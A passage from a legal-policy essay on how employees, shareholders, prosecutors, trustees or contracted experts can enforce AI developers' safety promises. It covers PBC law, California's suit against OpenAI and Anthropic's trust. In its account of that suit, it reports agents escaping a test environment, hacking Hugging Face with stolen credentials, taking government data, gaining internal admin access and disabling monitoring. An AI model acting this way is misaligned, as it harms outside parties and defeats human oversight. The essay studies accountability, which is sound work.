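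Measuring the public benefit is also difficult. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, said in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. A developer can argue that releasing a risky model serves humanity because the model will help cure diseases or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, and a judge is unlikely to call that argument irrational.

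Even a shareholder who wins may get little, since any damages would go to the company. Wilson Sonsini, one of the firms that advised Anthropic on its listing, also notes that the court in *Drakes Landing* thought an ordinary charter clause shielding directors from damages would protect the committee. Section 365(c) strengthens such clauses by providing that a failure to balance is not bad faith when there is no conflict of interest. A judge could still grant an injunction, but would more readily order the board to reconsider a release than forbid the release.

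#### The charter and the choice of court

A company's charter can change these rules, so shareholders should read it before suing. Under the Delaware Code, a charter can treat a failure to balance as bad faith, and it can require the company to publish its progress reports or obtain outside certification. By default, a public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders only every two years, and no law requires an independent audit of the report. Section 367 applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so a shareholder suing over a missing report should not need to own $2 million of stock.

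According to CNA, OpenAI's charter requires its board to consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. A shareholder might argue that enforcing this rule is different from enforcing the balancing duty, and so falls outside section 367. OpenAI would answer that the rule is one of its public benefit provisions, and that section 365(b) stops such provisions from creating duties to individuals. No court has decided the point.

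Many charters require shareholders to sue in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery hears cases without a jury. Delaware does not allow charters to bar such claims from the state's courts, so a company cannot use its charter to force them all into arbitration. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for shareholders bringing any derivative suit.

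Anthropic shareholders who would rather vote than sue have little chance of success. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the founders' 50.1% voting share applies to shareholder proposals generally.

#### Suing over a failure to oversee

A different kind of derivative suit may work better for safety claims. Directors of any Delaware company breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly fail to set up a system for monitoring legal compliance, or ignore clear warnings from one. This duty does not depend on section 365, so a shareholder with a single share can sue over it.

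Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the company's directors because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million, mostly or entirely from insurers, and changed the company more than all but a few retaliation claims have, by requiring it to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsperson for employees.

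Shareholders can cite a violation of SB 53 if a large AI developer ignores its own framework. They must still prove bad faith, and carelessness is not enough. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so a claim that the board has no oversight system would probably fail. A claim that the committee ignored repeated warnings would depend on the committee's records. Delaware lets shareholders inspect minutes and board papers if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing, and an employee's first-hand knowledge could supply that reason.

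### *People v. OpenAI*

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case arose from an attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in what it thought was an isolated environment. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), agents running on the models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

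The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that, in other incidents, agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and others gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

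The suit makes two claims, and neither is a claim for SB 53's own penalties:

- **Unfair competition.** The state says OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests, and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** The state says unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighs the tests' social value.

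Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The order would be similar to one that an uninjured tester cannot get. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair practices, give up profits from them, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

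The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger total. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalties were that large because the company had distributed so many brochures and other messages.

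CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the Attorney General. Those improvements could become OpenAI's best argument against an injunction, because injunctions are supposed to prevent future harm. The state can respond by citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. As of early December, no court had ruled on the allegations.

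### What the state needs from insiders

The Attorney General can bring these claims without showing the special injury or lost money required of private plaintiffs, and can demand documents before suing. Employees' arbitration agreements also do not bind the state. A California appeal court confirmed this in 2023, when it rejected Uber and Lyft's attempt to send the state's claims over their drivers to arbitration.

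These powers have not been enough to reveal what happened at OpenAI. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in the autumn and complains that OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The office says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. The Los Angeles Times reports that the office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

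An insider can tell investigators which documents exist, what an internal project name refers to and who attended a meeting, so they know what to subpoena next. Insiders can also show what managers knew. The state alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, and in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a nuisance case about lead paint, the companies' knowledge of the hazard was central to their liability. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the attack before the company dismissed him, would be an obvious witness.

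Section 1102.5 protects a current employee who gives the Attorney General information about a suspected breach of law, and a subpoena overrides a promise of confidentiality. But the employee cannot direct the case. The state may drop the claim they care about or settle for money without requiring better monitoring. The penalties go to public funds, and the informant receives no share, unlike in a *qui tam* suit.

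### Can insiders rely on prosecutors?

Critics can fairly object that prosecutors choose cases for political reasons and have limited staff. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is elected, and the state's budget benefits from the AI boom. Half of the state's AI-related venture capital in 2026 was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta, and the defendant is one of the world's richest companies. In April 2025, his office refused to join Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, saying it did not see how the suit served the public interest, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*.

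That refusal looks more like judgement than timidity, since the office also suspected Musk of wanting OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, and a jury later rejected his suit. Enforcement also doesn't depend on one official. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, months before California's Democratic attorney general did. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, and a separate criminal investigation. The suit alleges, among other things, that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). By November at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users.

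In California, district attorneys and some city attorneys can also bring unfair competition suits. An insider whom the Attorney General ignores could therefore go to San Francisco's district attorney or city attorney. The insider would need to report a suspected breach of law, because section 1107.1 does not list local prosecutors among those who may receive a report of danger alone.

The case for relying on public prosecutors is weaker when a breach has not hurt anyone. California sued after a highly publicised attack, and Florida sued after deaths. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards in February 2026, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm that it was investigating. A tester who reports a missing evaluation may hear nothing for months and cannot make the office act. Legislators could require the office to answer covered employees' reports within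 a fixed time and to give reasons if it declines to investigate. The annual summaries due from 2027 will at least show how many of these reports it receives.

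## Enforcement controlled by trustees

A developer could make its safety promises to a trustee, an independent person or body whose job is to enforce those promises for everyone they protect, instead of leaving enforcement to prosecutors. Companies that issue bonds have long used trustees this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body outside the company's management some power that bears on safety, but neither arrangement gives employees a right to sue.

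### How bond trustees work

A company that issues bonds may owe money to thousands of investors who do not know each other. It signs a contract called an indenture with a trustee, usually a bank, which can enforce the company's promises for all of them. A no-action clause in the indenture stops individual bondholders from suing over those promises until they have gone through the trustee. The clause that Judge Rivera quoted in *Quadrant Structured Prods. Co., Ltd. v Vertin* (2014), a decision of New York's highest court, sets these conditions:

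1. A bondholder gives the trustee written notice of the default.
2. Holders of a set share of the bonds ask the trustee to sue. Many indentures set the share at 25%, but this one required 50%.
3. They offer to cover the trustee's costs and liabilities.
4. The trustee fails to sue within 60 days, and has received no conflicting instruction under the indenture.

Only then can a bondholder sue alone.

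A trustee makes it worthwhile to enforce promises when losses are spread across many investors. Suppose a company breaks a promise and its $500 million of bonds lose 10% of their value. An investor who holds 1% of the bonds has lost $500,000 and would not spend $2 million on a lawsuit. A trustee could spend the same $2 million to recover up to $50 million for all the bondholders. The no-action clause also stops a small investor from bringing a weak suit in the hope of a settlement.

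Courts read these clauses narrowly. Quadrant, an investment company, held notes issued by Athilon and alleged that Athilon's new owner was draining the firm to benefit lower-ranking notes that the owner held. The clause covered only suits under "this Indenture" and did not mention the securities, so Rivera held that it did not block most of Quadrant's claims. The trustee could not have brought those claims, because its duties began only after a default. No clause can stop bondholders from suing the trustee for its own negligence, and federal law generally lets each bondholder sue for overdue payments.

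The main risk is that the trustee does nothing. The issuer usually chooses and pays the trustee, whose modest fee does not grow if it wins a lawsuit. After the 2008 financial crisis, investors in mortgage-backed securities sued several trustee banks for failing to act. Mondaq discusses one of these cases, which involved BlackRock funds.

A developer that copied these terms for its safety promises would need to change several of them. Every bondholder notices a missed payment, but perhaps two of a developer's 40 testers know about a missing evaluation. With a 25% threshold, those two would have to persuade eight colleagues to join them, and managers would probably hear about it. A 60-day wait would let the developer release the model long before anybody could sue. If the trustee gained its powers only after a serious incident, just as Athilon's trustee gained them only after a default, the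 trustee could not act on a missing evaluation.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it, so charity law offers another way to enforce its promises. A charity's assets exist to benefit the public, which is too large and vague a group to enforce a charity's duties itself. If anyone could sue, a charity might spend its money defending lawsuits. The law therefore gives the power to enforce these duties mainly to the state's attorney general.

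Some insiders can sue too. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a medical college's trustees objected that the majority was abandoning osteopathy, the kind of medicine the college existed to teach. The California Supreme Court let them sue, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity and trustees are well placed to notice a breach. For most California charities that are corporations, section 5142 of the Corporations Code now lists who can sue:

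- the charity itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer or a director
- someone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get them back)
- the Attorney General, or a private person whom the Attorney General authorises to sue, called a relator

In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who loses their seat during such a suit can continue it, so a board cannot end the suit by getting rid of the director who brought it. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply Delaware's rules instead, but directors and the state attorney general can also sue in Delaware.

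An ordinary employee is not on the list of people who can sue, but many courts make an exception for people with a "special interest" in the charity, usually members of a small, clearly defined group that the charity is meant to benefit. In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), New York's highest court let employees of certain companies sue to stop a foundation from giving away its assets, because the foundation had been set up to help those companies' employees. Courts may also consider whether the alleged misconduct is extreme and whether the attorney general is likely to act.

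A tester at OpenAI would have trouble meeting this test. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and the tester has no greater claim to that benefit than anyone else. Knowing about a breach would make the tester a good witness or a good candidate for relator, but would not by itself give them a special interest.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tested whether a donor could enforce the company's charitable purpose. Musk alleged that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned the nonprofit mission and enriched themselves. By the trial in spring 2026, his main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He also claimed that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

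Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he could not sue as a director. He relied on his donations, which came to $38 million according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) and about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI argued that he lacked standing because he had given the money through intermediaries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026, reasoning that accepting it would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce. Her ruling took a fairly generous view of a donor's rights, but it would not help an employee who had not donated money.

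In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, asked the court to accept a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Musk's case against the restructuring. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit staff who cared about safety. People who file such a brief do not need standing or a cause of action, but they have no control over the case and cannot demand documents, reject a settlement or appeal.

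On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The nine jurors took less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had filed the federal suit in August 2024, and the time limit for the trust claim was three years. Jurors found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, and rejected his argument that the three years should start from a later discovery. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Michigan Public (2026) reports.

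The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust and whether anybody breached it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a finding about what someone knew and when.

A director or donor who notices a breach and waits to see whether the board will correct it can lose the right to sue. California's Attorney General may still be able to sue, because the office has ten years to bring a charitable trust claim.

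### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection after more than a year of review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, Rob Bonta signed an agreement with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several terms about safety:

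- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's board must consider only the mission.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety.
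- The committee's chair, and within a year at least one other director, must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

These terms are much stronger than a published safety framework. The committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a model until someone had run a missing evaluation, without going to court first. But the memorandum requires no particular evaluation and sets no penalty for a breach.

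Only the Attorney General and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves any disputes, and the parties can end the memorandum whenever both consent in writing. An employee could hardly claim to be a third-party beneficiary, because the terms apply "only to the Parties". The company that builds the models is not a party, so if it ignored the memorandum, the Attorney General's simplest claim would be against the nonprofit for failing to control it. When Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, neither of his two claims was for breach of the memorandum.

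The contract that gives the committee its right of approval could be more useful in court. If the company released a model the committee had blocked, the nonprofit could sue it for breach of contract. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would in effect be deciding whether to sue themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

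Two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not have that conflict because they sit only on the nonprofit's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. If the other directors refused to enforce the contract, either of them could try to sue as a director, as the minority trustees did in *Holt*. They are probably in a better legal position than any other individuals to enforce OpenAI's safety obligations.

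Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. *Not For Private Gain*, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its September review of OpenAI's compliance, but found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The power to halt a release is of little use if nobody tells the committee about a reason to use it, and the campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the members about the earlier escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity by agents to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

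### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's registration statement, that share generally carries no other votes and has no economic rights. The seven co-founders jointly hold the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

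*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can choose directors who would do so.

Others can override the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the Trust's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an original design in which a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was due to grow over time. The article calls this power a "failsafe" for stockholders. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees hold a separate Class E stock that votes on a few specified matters,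 which gives them some collective influence. They could use it to weaken the Trust or to defend it.

#### Choosing directors and enforcing duties

The right to choose directors is different from the right to enforce a duty. If the trustees learned that Anthropic had released a model without an evaluation it promised, they could urge the directors they elected to order the evaluation, and replace any who refused. Those directors would have a majority of the board if all four of their seats were filled. This process could take days, while a lawsuit would take months or years.

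The trustees would need a legal claim to get a judge to order the evaluation, and the Class T share supports few claims. A single share with no economic value falls far short of the stake required for a section 367 suit over the company's public benefit. The trustees might use it to claim that the board had ignored its oversight duties, but a judge could doubt whether a shareholder with no financial interest can represent the others. Delaware also lets shareholders ask a court to settle a disputed election or removal of directors, and the trustees could probably win such a case if Anthropic refused to recognise a director they had appointed. The court would then be enforcing their right to choose a director, without deciding what the director had to do about safety.

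An employee has even less to enforce, because the trustees can choose directors but don't have to. Under the 2023 terms, the company and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough could enforce the trust agreement, but employees and the public could not. Anthropic has acknowledged that public benefit status alone does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". The Trust is supposed to make up for this, but it does not let those stakeholders hold the directors or trustees accountable in court.

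The Trust has also been slow to use its power. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive could normally break a tie, so the Trust's directors could not outvote management's side until the trustees appointed a fourth.

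The trustees choose their own successors. This protects them from shareholders who want faster growth, but nobody outside the company's ownership can easily replace a trustee who is too passive. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, described the design to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Employees who go straight to the trustees with a warning may have no protection from retaliation. Trustees do not fit the lists of recipients in sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, because they are not public officials, do not work for the company, and have no direct authority over its staff. It is similarly unclear whether the law protects reports to members of OpenAI's safety committee, who sit on the board of a different organisation from the one that employs most researchers. A developer could help by naming these people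 as official recipients in its internal policy and promising not to punish anyone for contacting them. Until then, the safest route is to report to the Attorney General or through the internal channel.

### Contracts with several named people

A developer could instead give the right to enforce a promise to several people at once. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, an online essay that credits the core idea to the law professor Gabriel Weil, suggests this for promises to AI systems. A developer might want to offer a possibly misaligned model some future compensation for working safely, but the model cannot sign a contract or sue, so it has little reason to believe the offer. Under *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, the scheme would work as follows:

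1. The developer signs a separate contract with each of several people whom the model trusts.
2. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer. This gives the developer something in exchange for its promise.
3. The developer promises to pay each person if the model behaves safely and would spend the money acceptably.
4. Each person promises the model to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce this last promise.

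If the developer did not pay, each person could sue for breach of their own contract. The model would have to trust those people to keep their word, but it would not have to trust the developer or depend on a court recognising the rights of an AI system.

Readers of the essay objected that a developer that controls everything a model sees could show it a fake contract, and that a very capable model might expect to gain more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. One commenter worried that prominent researchers would come to feel obliged to a system that is good at manipulating people. The essay deals only with models that cannot yet take over. Its author replied that faking the evidence would be harder if a model could browse the internet and talk to the named people by video.

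The idea may work better for promises to humans. A developer could promise each of five outside experts that it would run a certain evaluation before every release, in return for their advice on the results. Each expert would be a party to a contract, so none would have to qualify as a third-party beneficiary. The contract would need to provide for an injunction or a fixed payment, because skipping an evaluation would cause the experts no financial loss.

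Five people are less likely than one trustee to all do nothing. Suppose each has a 60% chance of suing over a breach they know about, and they decide independently:

- One trustee: 60%
- At least one of five people: 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

But if news of the breach has only a 30% chance of reaching them, the chance of a suit falls to about 18% with one trustee and 30% with five people. Adding people therefore helps much more with timidity than with secrecy. Their decisions would also not be fully independent, since experts in a small field share friends, funders and hopes of future work with the developer. And the developer might have to defend five suits over one breach, which no-action clauses exist to prevent.

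### Individual, collective and trustee control compared

| | Individual | Collective | Trustee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | First-hand, but limited to one person's work | Depends on members, leaks and company records | Whatever the developer or its staff pass on, unless the trustee can inspect |
| Cost | Falls on one person, who may also lose a job | Shared, but organising takes effort | Usually paid by the developer or a fund |
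| Independence | Weak while employed, stronger afterwards | Mixed, because shareholders also want profits | Depends on who appoints and pays the trustee |
| Speed | A report takes a day; a suit can take years | Usually months or years | Possibly days, if the trustee has a clear power |
| Risk of abuse | Personal grudges, or a weak claim brought for a settlement | Pressure for money, or a competitor buying shares to sue | Inaction, or loyalty to the developer |
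| Remedy | Mostly a job or money | Damages, penalties and sometimes changes in governance | Whatever the contract or charter allows, including a halt to a release |

Suppose a publicly traded developer promises in its framework to test whether a new model would sabotage its own monitoring. The developer releases the model on 1 March without running the test, and only one tester and the tester's manager know it was skipped.

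If individuals control enforcement, the tester can report the breach to the Attorney General on 2 March and is protected from retaliation for doing so, but cannot ask a judge to order the test. If the company dismisses the tester, a court might award compensation two years later, when the model is probably obsolete.

Collective control is at a disadvantage from the start because shareholders do not know about the missing test. Even after they find out, their derivative suit would have to overcome the strong legal protection for directors' decisions. The tester's colleagues could protest together about being rushed, but they could not make the company run the test.

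A trustee with a contractual right to block untested releases could get a result in March. The company might withdraw the model as soon as the trustee complained. If it refused, a judge would only have to decide whether the test had taken place. But the trustee would still depend on the tester for information, and might prefer to stay on good terms with the company that pays it.

I think the best arrangement would give the trustee the first chance to act and the tester a way around it. A contract could do this with a modified no-action clause:

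1. Any covered employee can report a missing evaluation to the trustee, and the developer promises not to retaliate.
2. The trustee can inspect the evaluation records at once, and has five working days to get the test done or go to court.
3. If it does neither, the employee who made the report can sue, without needing support from 25% of the staff.
4. The employee can seek an order to run the test and suspend the release, but no damages. A fund that the developer has paid into in advance covers reasonable legal costs.

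The short wait filters out mistakes, and employees have little reason to sue for money because they cannot win damages. An employee with a grudge could still cause a costly delay, so a judge should be able to dismiss the case as soon as the developer produces the completed test. A legislature could require such terms, or a large customer could insist on them before buying.
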